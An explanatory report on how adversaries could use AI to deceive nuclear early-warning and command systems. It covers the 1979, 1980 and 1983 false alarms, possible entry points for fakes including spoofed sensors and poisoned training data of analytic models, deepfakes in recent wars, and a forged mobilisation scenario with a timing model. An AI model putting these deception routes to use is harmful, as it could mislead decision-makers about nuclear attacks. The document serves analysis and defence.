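# AI-driven deception of nuclear command systems, and whether AIs can guard against it by checking one another

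## How nuclear-armed states decide whether an attack is real

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders. Early warning is the part of NC3 that detects missile launches and judges whether an attack is under way. An adversary could use AI to try to fool early warning, either by fabricating evidence of an attack or by making genuine evidence look fake. One proposed defence is to have several AI systems test each other's sources and reasoning before any information reaches the person who decides. Warning officers have checked satellites and radars against each other in a similar way since the Cold War, and this has stopped a false alarm more than once.

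US doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from NC3, the means by which the president exercises it. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that people often conflate the two. An order to fire is an act of NC2, while the satellite that detected a launch, the officer who assessed it and the secure line to the White House are all part of NC3. A president can therefore keep full authority and still make a decision based on false information.

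*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates that the US NC3 system comprises more than 200 separate ground, air and space systems, most of which carry ordinary military traffic as well as nuclear. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, adds that many other networks and sensors feed into NC3, or could, and that even the fullest official descriptions leave them out. This makes it hard to say where NC3 ends, and therefore whether there is AI inside it.

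### Always and never

Specialists sum up NC3's requirements as "always/never": nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never work otherwise. The official terms are positive control for "always" and negative control for "never" (Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists).

Redundancy is mostly meant to ensure that nuclear weapons can always be used when ordered. Command aircraft can take over if an attack destroys the centres on the ground, and launch orders go out over several kinds of radio at once so that at least one copy arrives. Other safeguards are meant to ensure that the weapons are never used without authorisation. Permissive action links, electronic locks inside most US weapons, prevent arming without the right code, and the two-person rule stops any one operator from acting alone. Hays points out that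 the designers of the locks meant them to slow the process down.

Early warning can lead to a false alarm, where an attack is reported that isn't real, or a missed attack, where a real one is dismissed. Requiring more evidence before sounding the alarm makes false alarms less likely but missed attacks more likely. Gathering that evidence also takes time, and the time available depends on where the missile was launched.

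### From a launch to the president

If Russia fired a salvo of land-based intercontinental missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the engines. Hays expects the first indications of any ballistic missile attack to come from the present US fleet, the Space-Based Infrared System. Its Cold War predecessor, the Defense Support Program, gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning, according to the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

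Radar detects a missile later than satellites do, because the curvature of the Earth hides the missile from a ground station until it has climbed high enough. The US early-warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and northern England cover the polar routes, and in the 1960s they could give about 15 minutes of warning. Subtracting that from the missile's flight time leaves ten to fifteen minutes in which satellites supply the only direct evidence, so waiting for the radars can use up half the available time.

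Meanwhile officers have to judge what the sensors show. In the arrangement of 1979–80, which is the best documented, sensor data flowed to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its assessment on to three other command centres: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, its alternate in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. These centres also received some satellite and radar data directly. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified files, describes three levels of conference call among them:

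- A Missile Display Conference was routine. Some 1,500 to 2,000 events a year led to one, and fewer than 100 of those looked like a possible threat to North America.
- A Threat Assessment Conference brought in senior officers, up to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and set off protective steps such as launching airborne command posts.
- A Missile Attack Conference brought in the president. Nobody had convened one before 1980, and probably nobody has since.

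Hays describes a similar series of conferences today, the last of which oversees the sending of orders. Public sources give no official timetable for the assessment itself. The closest available guide is the record of false alarms below, in which officers took three to six minutes to reach a correct verdict and, in one case, about half an hour to act on it.

If the warning still appears credible, the command center in the Pentagon connects the president, the defense secretary and the military commanders. A military aide opens the briefcase that holds the strike options. The president chooses one and proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on or near him. The Pentagon then sends a short encrypted order to the forces. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, writes in his memoirs that the president has three to seven minutes to decide on retaliation. That figure is uncertain because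 Gates attributes it to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in a story about a night-time phone call whose details and date are in some doubt.

Submarine-launched missiles leave much less time. Hays puts the warning at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, but "only minutes" for a submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic one. The coastal radars of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes' warning of a launch off the North American coast. Gates gives the same figure for the president's decision alone, so there would have been no time left for assessment.

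Time matters most to a leader who intends to launch before the incoming warheads land. The United States does not say whether it would do so. Hays says US plans contain elements of three options: launching once warning is unambiguous, launching after the first detonations, and riding out the whole attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when launching under attack became an established option in US war plans. Before then, the procedure relied on confirming that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

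### Other nuclear-armed states

This account describes the American system because the public documents are American. Saltini and colleagues compare five countries, but their comparison has much less detail on those outside the United States. Russia, like the United States, runs a Cold War-era network that links hundreds of nodes to a single decision-maker. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that could pass launch orders to the missile force if nuclear explosions were going off and contact with the leadership had failed. A few officers in a bunker remained part of the chain. The National Security Archive says Perimeter may still have been operational in the early 1990s and that only Russian declassification could show what happened to it.

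China has a simpler system with less old hardware, so it can install new technology faster. India and Pakistan each give the decision to a body under the prime minister. India has a Political Council supported by an Executive Council, and Pakistan has a National Command Authority, which the military's Strategic Plans Division runs. Both countries have few command centres, all close to the capital, so one failure could do a lot of damage. Few warning times have been published for any of these four states. On Hays's general figure for regional missiles, India and Pakistan would have only minutes of warning if one attacked the other, and it is not clear from public sources what second check either could complete in that time.

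### Two kinds of sensor

The United States guards against false alarms with dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming an attack with two types of sensor that rely on different physical effects. The two types are satellites that detect heat and radars that detect reflected radio waves. Something that causes a false reading in one usually won't affect the other, so agreement between them is much stronger evidence of an attack than a second reading from the same type of sensor.

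A single sensor can give a false warning, even with high confidence. In October 1960 a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system generated a report of a missile attack. On 3 October 1979 one of three radars on the US West Coast indicated, "with high confidence", that a submarine had launched a missile which would come down 150 nautical miles off Oregon. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the congressional auditors at GAO, the object was a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, told him in the memo *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the Pentagon had brought Odom into a conference call about the warning at four in the morning.

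A second sensor cannot always settle whether an attack is real, and the same auditors describe one such case. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces launched four missiles during a submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands, and one seemed to be heading for the United States. The missiles were real, so more sensors could only have confirmed that a missile was there. The officers needed to know where it would land and why it had been fired.

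### November 1979: the training tape

On 9 November 1979 displays at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. The picture came from a test scenario that had got into the live warning system. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that four months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual, more definite account that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake.

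Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*, explains how officers worked out that the attack was false. The infrared satellites detected none of the launches on the NORAD display, and the radars detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles it showed in flight. The satellites, their data links and the radars were all working normally. Officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed discrepancies in under sixty seconds because some of the sensors sent them data on lines that bypassed NORAD's computers. Everyone involved had judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

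No sensor had failed, but false data had entered the computers that combine the sensors' readings. The separate lines saved the situation by letting officers check the readings before they were combined. This is an example of dual phenomenology working, although the name suggests that the protection comes from using sensors based on two kinds of physics. Such sensors would not have helped an officer who could see only the combined picture.

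Brown told Carter that the episode was on the whole reassuring, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) instructed diplomats to tell NATO allies that no strategic nuclear unit had taken any step towards a higher alert. Brown and the State Department both had reasons to sound calm. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that Minuteman missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews manned their aircraft that day, which is hard to reconcile with the telegram. Nobody disputes that ten fighters took off, or that the president's airborne command post took off without him. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, sent Carter a message about the "tremendous danger" of such errors.

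The officers were also lucky. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that relations between Washington and Moscow were calm enough that people doubted the warning from the start. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same false data might have led to a worse outcome during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Some of the apparent success of sensor checking in 1979 came from the existing belief that an attack was unlikely, and that belief would be weakest in a crisis.

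### June 1980: the faulty chip

Seven months later a chip worth less than fifty cents caused a second alarm. NORAD's computers constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, as a way of testing the lines. The chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* pieces together the early morning of 3 June from accounts that do not always agree:

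- **02:25** The Strategic Air Command's display shows two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200.
- **02:27** The duty controller there sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines.
- **02:28** NORAD gives the all-clear: no sensor has detected anything.
- **02:29** The Strategic Air Command has the engines shut down, but the crews stay aboard.
- **02:31** The display now shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles.
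- **02:37** The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles.
- **02:39** The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a Missile Display Conference. A minute later NORAD assesses the information as false.
- **02:49** The duty officer moves up to a Threat Assessment Conference.
- **02:51** The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off.
- **02:54** NORAD formally answers "no".
- **02:57** The conference ends.

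As in 1979, satellites and radars showed no attack. This evidence was available within three minutes, but the alarm lasted another twenty-nine, by which time a real salvo of intercontinental missiles would have landed, on Cold War figures. A Senate inquiry found that everyone at the command posts had been convinced the data were wrong, and said the alert was upgraded to a Threat Assessment Conference to close the incident and make sure all parties knew there was no threat. The reconstruction finds this account far too generous, and the criticism has some merit, since the higher conference led to an aircraft being launched. Operators could see the direct sensor data, but they kept giving weight to a screen of random numbers because their checklists covered what to do when numbers appeared and not what to do when no one trusted the machine.

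The false warning recurred on 6 June, after NORAD restored its computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the error. This time NORAD formally ruled out an attack in under four minutes. The Strategic Air Command still sent its crews to start their engines, and did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false reading. The chip may not fully explain the false alarms. It accounts for displays full of twos and zeros, but not for a count of 9,000 missiles that appeared for a few seconds at the alternate command center on 28 May, and Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect part fail again in tests. The line-test message was itself a kind of safety measure, but it had given the system another way to fail. The GAO describes the repairs as a new format for that message and error checking on outgoing warnings.

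### September 1983: Petrov's alarm

The Soviet case is better known but rests on much thinner records. On 26 September 1983, the satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles (UPI, 2019). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge at the warning centre near Moscow. The system was newly installed, and Petrov later said that he had broken protocol by refusing to report the alert to his superiors, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). Later accounts usually attribute the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which can look like a burning missile engine to an infrared sensor.

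In the 1979 and 1980 false alarms, officers had working sensors that contradicted the display. In 1983, Petrov's satellite system was itself the source of the error, and ground radars cannot detect a missile launched from the other side of the world until it rises over the horizon. He seems to have relied instead on the argument that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. The argument was good and he was right, but an attacker who knew that warning officers reasoned this way could start with a small salvo. It is also unclear how long he took to decide, because no record comparable to the American minute-by-minute logs is public.

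### AI in and around NC3

All the false data in these cases came from accidents. The warning systems of the time were already heavily computerised, and they have included an older kind of AI for years. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe missile-warning software that applies fixed rules to sensor data, identifies a launch and its trajectory, and passes the result to people for validation. They also describe Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Previously, the data sat in separate systems and nobody could see all of it together. The 1979 case suggests that merging the data could also have a drawback if officers ever look only at the merged picture, because they would have nothing to check it against.

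US officials have said openly that they want more AI in nuclear command, though most of what they have said concerns plans. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which took over the Strategic Air Command's nuclear role, said in October 2024 that it was developing AI-enabled decision-support tools. In March 2025 he told the Senate that it "will use" AI to speed up human decision-making, with a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) reports that other officers said that month that they wanted AI to pick the fastest and safest route for a launch order, predict maintenance problems or spot trends in cybersecurity data. One of them, Major General Ty Neuman, said the reason to keep a human in the loop was that if the input data were corrupt, there would be no way of knowing whether the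 output was right, but a human who sees only the output would have the same problem.

Experts have to infer whether modern AI is already inside NC3, and they disagree. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that integration is under way, citing Cotton's statements and agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let US nuclear laboratories test their language models. Shanahan, writing two months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures, though he called its arrival in neighbouring systems "all but certain". Part of the disagreement is over what counts as AI, since Mishra and Reiner include a rule-based launch detector and Shanahan evidently does not. The laboratory agreements are weak evidence of integration, because testing a model on nuclear questions is very different from connecting it to a warning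 system. Cotton's testimony is stronger evidence, and is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's claim, because it refers to adopting AI "into the nuclear systems architecture", but it describes an intention and does not show that integration has begun.

In January 2026 Hays described this use of AI as mostly exploratory and experimental. The Missile Defense Agency had tested algorithms for telling missile tracks apart in cluttered surroundings, and the Air Force had an AI-driven battle-management network that it had not formally brought into nuclear operations. AI is further along in intelligence analysis, where Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, uses it to find objects in surveillance data. Shanahan worries about such systems outside the nuclear chain of command, where AI could shape what a president believes about a crisis without anyone in the chain knowing that it had.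 There is no public evidence that any state has fielded AI systems in nuclear command that check one another's work before a warning is passed up.

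## What machine deception is and where it could enter

Machine deception here means false or misleading information that an adversary uses AI to produce or deliver, with the intent to mislead. A test scenario in 1979 and a faulty chip in 1980 put false warnings of attack on American screens, but neither counts because nobody intended to deceive.

Several other problems can look identical to machine deception from inside a command post. Sensor faults, like the one Petrov faced in 1983, involve no deceiver, and neither do AI hallucinations, in which a model produces a false output from genuine inputs. In the Foreign Affairs essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) warns that an AI system interpreting early-warning data could hallucinate an attack and leave US officials in Petrov's position. Ordinary hackers usually want to steal data or shut a system down. Sharon Weiner,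 who teaches international relations at American University, told the online magazine Coda Story that an intruder might instead want "to insert unreliable data". Such a break-in can deliver machine deception, but a hacker who typed in a false missile count by hand would be using an older method. An AI could also mislead its own operators, which is a separate problem because there may be no adversary.

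These distinctions depend on cause and intent, which a display doesn't show. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* warns that as military AI systems become more complex, it gets harder to tell foreign interference from a system failure. Officers with a few minutes to judge a warning don't have time to work out first which one they are facing. The difference matters more to the people who design safeguards, because dual phenomenology, which checks a warning with two kinds of sensor, protects well against faults, but an adversary could try to fool both kinds in matching ways.

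Deception can also bypass the warning system. *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) distinguishes adversaries' use of AI to interfere with nuclear command from their use of it to expose decision-makers to disinformation. Unlike interference, disinformation doesn't require access to NC3, since it can reach a president through a phone.

### Hard cases

Suppose that during a crisis an adversary's software finds a genuine, accurate report of bombers leaving their base for a routine exercise, and pushes it to thousands of accounts that foreign officials follow. Lin's essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, includes "true-but-misleading information" among the things that can raise nuclear risk. The definition used here also covers such information if AI delivers it and the aim is to mislead.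 To catch the deception, someone would have to ask whether the report supports the conclusion that an attack is coming, because a check on its source would find nothing wrong.

A real exercise staged to trigger an algorithm is harder to classify. The satellite accurately records what is on the ground, but the adversary has arranged the scene to fool the software that analyses the image. Edward Geist, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, told Coda Story that Russia already uses physical methods to deceive satellites. It covers its mobile missiles with camouflage netting when they are parked. When they move, lasers on their vehicles blind passing satellites and crews set out decoy missiles. None of this needs AI, so it falls outside the definition. Physical deception would meet the definition if the adversary used AI to work out which arrangement of vehicles would trigger an opponent's classifier.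 Geist thinks this is feasible, because an adversary can use the techniques that AI researchers developed for analysis to optimise deception. With or without AI, the image is authentic, so a test for tampering would not flag it.

The last case is a leader who sincerely reposts a fake. Dumbacher writes that President Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes (convincingly altered or invented video, images or audio), as do many of his close advisers. A leader who thinks the video is real isn't deceiving anyone. Whether the episode counts as machine deception depends on who made the video and why, so a prank that went wrong would not count. The repost still affects what other governments see. Dumbacher notes that US officials trying to verify an attack might look at foreign leaders' recent statements, and their counterparts abroad presumably do the same. A checker that traced the repost to the leader's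 account would correctly report that the leader had posted it, even though the video was fake.

### Entry points, from the sensors outward

An adversary could introduce false information at many points between a missile field and a president. In general, the closer the point is to the launch decision, the more the adversary must control.

To deceive the warning sensors, an adversary would have to create a heat source that an infrared satellite mistakes for a missile engine, or get into the data links and ground computers and replace the readings. The false missiles would also need radar tracks that matched in time, speed and direction, or a comparison with radar would expose them. AI could help to generate consistent data. There is no public record of anyone doing this to a nuclear warning system, and it is difficult because two kinds of sensor must be fooled at once. It would be much easier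 for an adversary who got in after the point where computers combine the readings, as the test scenario did by accident in 1979. It is also hard to be sure that every route is closed. Shanahan points out that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 NC3 systems. Crude methods can work too. Geist told Coda Story that tests of the American air defence system of the 1950s showed that most Soviet bombers could have got through, often by using simple decoys.

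An impostor could target two kinds of call. Speaking on the conference calls that assess a warning would require access to a secure military line. A call between governments may require little more than the right number and a convincing voice, which is now easy to fake. In *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) already thought that nearly any actor in a conflict could generate realistic audio and video of an opponent's political and military leaders. Dumbacher proposes that participants in critical national security calls should consider only verified and unaltered data. That would exclude doctored images, but much of what people say on such calls is judgement, which can't be checked against an original file.

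Intelligence feeds, such as drone video, satellite pictures and reports from the field, are more exposed. An adversary can break into the feed or control the scene a sensor records, and it already controls the scene on its own territory. A 2021 paper on "deepfake geography" simulated satellite pictures, and scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory produced images showing vegetation that did not exist and signs of drought where water levels were normal. Coda Story observes that someone could in theory do the same with troops or missile launchers. The targets would include systems like Project Maven. A large volume of fakes can also do harm even if no single one is convincing. Lin lists overloaded analysts and shorter decision times among the ways AI could raise the risk of escalation, in a passage from the Bulletin essay quoted by Drollette (2026) in *Introduction*. Lin illustrates the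 danger with three hypothetical scenarios.

To corrupt a commercial satellite company's image archive, an adversary would have to break into the company or recruit someone inside, but it can make an image that merely looks like the company's with a consumer app. On 30 July 2026 Google added a feature to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see there. Matt Korda, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), used it to put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one. After criticism, Google temporarily withdrew the feature the next day. Korda doubts that such images alone are likely to start wars or influence targeting, and he worries more about panic and damage to the field of satellite analysis. A government with its own satellites can check an image by photographing the site again, but journalists,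 researchers and poorer states depend on the companies.

That dependence became a problem in the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Planet Labs, which runs the largest fleet of Earth-observation satellites, extended its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Its competitor Vantor blocked images of US and allied bases. Both companies said they were not acting on government orders. Withholding real images may protect troops, but it also removes the quickest way for outsiders to expose fake ones.

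News and social media are open to anyone with an account. This matters to nuclear command because, Dumbacher says, US officials trying to verify an attack might check social media and foreign news for context and accounts from the ground. A fake can also reach them through a respectable source. During the Iran war, Der Spiegel and other German outlets received pictures from an agency called SalamPix, whose material had reached German image databases through a French agency, Abaca Press. Der Spiegel removed several from its coverage because they were very likely AI-generated. An Iranian photographer admitted passing on images from a platform of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's ideological armed force, without labelling them. An intelligence analyst who found such a picture on several news sites might mistake a single upload for several independent confirmations.

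The training data of analytic models are the entry point furthest from the decision, since an adversary would have to corrupt them months or years before a crisis. The Atlantic Council lists poisoned training data among the ways to attack military AI, along with spoofed sensors and severed data relays. Getting into a classified dataset would be hard, but Dumbacher points out a weakness peculiar to nuclear warning: there are hardly any real attacks to learn from. A model would probably have to train on missile tests, space tracking and synthetic data. The adversary carries out many of those tests itself, so it could in principle use some of them to mislead the model about what an attack looks like. This is conjecture, but it would require no hacking.

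### Fakes in recent wars

Most documented cases come from the outermost part of this chain, social media and news. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In 2023 another seemed to show Vladimir Putin interrupting state television to declare full mobilisation. Dumbacher describes the Zelensky video as widely shared and says that people believed the Putin fake, but does not say how many or for how long. She does not report that either affected a military decision. Both leaders could appear in public and contradict the fakes.

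In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days. This case has the most obvious nuclear danger but is among the worst documented. Two news reports mention fake satellite imagery from the fighting: Chopra's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (2026), for the AFP news agency, and Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war*. Neither identifies a particular image or says who believed the fakes or how quickly they were exposed. It would be useful to know whether officials in either capital saw them.

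There is much more evidence from the Iran war, which began at the end of February 2026. The Decoder reports that The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos in the war's first two weeks, including fabricated explosions in Tel Aviv. After the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have attacked the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, AI-generated pictures of a burning ship spread widely. The United States said the attack had failed and the ship was undamaged. Hindustan Times says that television news channels also broadcast AI-generated videos, one of which appeared to show an Iranian ballistic missile hitting Tel Aviv.

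The best-documented fake of the war was a satellite image. The Tehran Times, a state-aligned newspaper, posted "before" and "after" pictures that it said showed the destruction of US radar equipment at a base in Qatar. The "after" picture was an AI-altered Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain from the previous year. Chopra reports that one clue was a row of cars parked in the same positions in the original and altered images. The Financial Times exposed the fake within about five days of the start of the war, when the post had nearly a million views. Chopra later put the image's audience in the millions, across several languages, though this may include copies. Neither figure measures how many people believed the picture.

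Hindustan Times reports that genuine Planet Labs imagery did show damage to the American system. The picture was fake, but the claim that Iran had hit US radar equipment was partly true. An analyst who proved the picture fake and concluded that the radar was unharmed would have been wrong. Any system for checking evidence needs to assess separately whether an image is real and whether the event it shows happened.

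No public source connects any of these fakes to a decision about nuclear weapons. This fits Korda's view that images alone are unlikely to start a war, but the evidence is weaker because governments keep records of such decisions secret for a long time.

One false claim known to have reached nuclear-armed governments directly hardly needed AI. In October 2022, after a run of Russian setbacks in Ukraine, Russia's defence minister telephoned NATO counterparts and told them that Ukraine was planning to use a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material. The Moscow Times' *Russia Claims Ukraine in 'Final Stage' of Creating 'Dirty Bomb'* (2022) reports that a Russian general then repeated the accusation in public. Bunn (2022), in *Russia’s “dirty bomb” disinformation, annotated*, writes that there was never any evidence for it. According to Detector Media, France, Britain and the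 United States, which all have nuclear weapons, issued a joint statement calling the claim a lie. The analyst Polina Sinovets, as summarised by Drollette, argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation in this campaign to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance, so that Ukraine and its allies would not destroy the 20,000 to 30,000 troops Russia was withdrawing from Kherson. Even if deepfakes played a part, the minister made the main accusation himself by phone, and it failed because the governments he called did not believe him.

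### What an adversary might want

The most alarming aim would be to provoke a nuclear strike by convincing a state that it is under attack. A nuclear-armed adversary has little reason to try this, because the retaliation would fall on its own territory, but a third party might gain more. Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* considers how non-state actors and proxies could use deepfakes and bots to make nuclear-armed states exaggerate a threat. Such groups would find it much harder than a major power to reach warning sensors, so the actors with the most reason to provoke a war are probably the least able to do so. They could still worsen a crisis through social media. Dumbacher also describes less extreme uses, such as creating a pretext for war or building public support for one.

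A state that really is attacking has more reason to delay the defender's response. Coda Story raises the possibility that someone might hide an attack behind images of peace and quiet. The attacker could also let the defender see the launch and then make the evidence for it look fake. Doubt could be enough, because one more round of checking could use up the few minutes a president might have to decide. How much the attacker would gain depends on the defender's forces. Dumbacher argues that the United States can put accuracy ahead of speed because it could still retaliate after an attack. A state whose weapons might not survive would have more to fear from a delay.

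People in Iran faced a non-nuclear version of this confusion in June 2025, during the earlier war with Israel. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot 2026, written with Mahsa Alimardani) describes AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulating alongside real ones. Residents had to guess whether a warning was a manipulation or meant that bombs were coming. They also had to guess because Israel's evacuation notices were often vague or came at night during an internet blackout, and because decades of official lies had taught many Iranians to discount their government's statements about the danger.

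An adversary may also want to destroy trust in evidence generally. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* uses the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit deceivers gain once people know that anything could be fake, which lets them dismiss inconvenient evidence as well as invent false evidence. Its example is Donald Trump's baseless accusation that Kamala Harris's presidential campaign had posted AI-generated pictures of large crowds at its rallies. An accuser can do this without making a deepfake, because people already know that deepfakes exist.

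During the Iran war, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Iran's foreign minister later posted a photograph of rows of small graves, which some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called AI-generated. Later verification confirmed that it was authentic. Rigot points out that the Iranian state had itself long dismissed evidence of its own violence as fabrication.

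Doubt can also spread without a deliberate liar. On 12 March, Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, gave a televised press conference, and social media users seized on a frame in which he seemed to have six fingers. Posts with millions of views claimed that the video was AI-generated and that he might be dead. Artvoice's *Netanyahu Dead?* (2026) reported the next day that fact-checkers at Lead Stories had examined the government's original upload and found that the extra finger was a shadow from a crease in his palm. Israel National News' *Netanyahu's dead?* reported that he was still answering questions about the rumour on 15 March, when he held up his hands to the camera so that viewers could count his fingers.

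In this case the original was available from an official source, the correction was quick, and the subject was alive to deny the story. All of these advantages might be absent in a nuclear crisis. Weiner described to Coda Story a spiral in which officials have good data but can no longer trust their own assessment, because they assume the adversary would have faked the data. They could then dismiss a real attack, or a reassurance such as a video message from a foreign leader explaining that a missile launch was an accident.

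## Whether deception can outrun human checking

Officials who suspect a fake can usually expose it given enough time, so the main worry about AI deception is that they won't have enough. Chaudhry and Klein's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a policy paper for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, describes a hypothetical case in which a convincing fake video or recording signals that an adversary intends to use nuclear weapons. They argue that missiles fly so fast that nobody would have time to vet it, and that leaders might default to a nuclear response, but they give no measurements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) makes the broader claim that AI may shorten the time available to respond to many kinds of threats.

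The argument has four premises and needs all of them:

1. AI makes convincing fakes quickly, and the fakes agree with one another.
2. They reach decision-makers quickly.
3. People cannot refute them before the decision is due.
4. Leaders would act on them before anyone had refuted them.

### The timing condition

Deception works if decision-makers believe it before contrary evidence arrives and before the deadline for their decision. Start a clock when the first fake appears. Let *B* be the time at which they believe the false claim, *R* the time at which they receive evidence strong enough to change their minds, and *D* the deadline. The condition is then:

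*B* < *R* and *B* < *D*

Fast, convincing fakes make *B* small, and slow checking makes *R* large. Meeting the condition only gives the deceiver a period in which the leader believes something false. Whether harm follows depends on when the leader acts. If he acts as soon as he is convinced, at *B*, a refutation one minute later is useless. If he waits until the deadline, the deception fails whenever *R* comes before *D*. Waiting appears to carry no risk in this model, but a real leader may not know when the deadline is.

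For an adversary hiding a real attack, *B* doesn't matter: it wins if the defender is still unsure at *D*.

### A forged mobilisation order

Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours, North and South, are in a stand-off after a border clash, and a third party wants them to fight. The third party forges an order from North's general staff telling missile brigades to leave their garrisons and prepare to fire. South's leaders think North could be ready to fire an hour after such an order, and they want to scatter their own mobile launchers before then. All times in this example are illustrative.

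- **Minute 0:** The forged order appears on a messaging channel that South's intelligence service watches.
- **Minute 4:** An account that normally posts commercial satellite pictures posts an altered one, with launchers on the road outside a northern garrison.
- **Minute 7:** On a frequency that South monitors, the forgers broadcast a synthetic conversation in which two northern officers grumble about the short notice.
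- **Minute 12:** Two news sites report the order and cite the picture.
- **Minute 20:** An analyst tells South's leaders that four kinds of source agree.
- **Minute 25:** The leaders believe it.
- **Minute 50:** Another analyst notices that the picture has the same shadows as one taken last year.
- **Minute 60:** The deadline for scattering the launchers passes.
- **Minute 90:** South's own satellite passes over the garrison and photographs the launchers in their sheds.

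Here *B* is 25, *D* is 60 and *R* is 90, so the deception works. The discovery at minute 50 doesn't count as *R* because it disposes only of the picture. The order and the intercept still stand, and so do the news reports unless someone remembers that they relied on the picture. Changing the times changes the result:

| South's own picture arrives | Deadline | Leaders act once convinced (minute 25) | Leaders wait for the deadline |
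|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 90 | Minute 60 | Deception works | Deception works |
| Minute 45 | Minute 60 | Deception works | Deception fails |
| Minute 90 | Minute 360 | Deception works | Deception fails |
| Minute 20 | Minute 60 | Deception fails | Deception fails |

Scattering launchers is a long way from firing them. But North's satellites would photograph real launchers leaving southern garrisons, and the photographs would still be genuine even if the order were proved a forgery. North would then have good reason to scatter its own launchers, which would make the forged order look true after all. A deception can therefore do serious damage without bringing anyone close to a launch decision, if it triggers a step the other side can see.

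### How quickly AI can make the fakes

The best figures on production speed are for video. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) generated 2,420 clips of people speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. They made 1,626 of these with models that anyone can download. A five-second clip took between 3 and 33 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, and all 1,626 took about 440 processor-hours, or roughly six days on three processors. They made the rest with commercial services, but left out official statements there because of the platforms' restrictions. Such restrictions might stop a prankster, but a state can run the downloadable models itself.

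How fast a deceiver can produce false material matters less than it seems, because the deceiver can prepare everything before anyone starts checking. Speed matters more when the deceiver has to improvise, for example by producing a second document to answer a journalist's question about the first.

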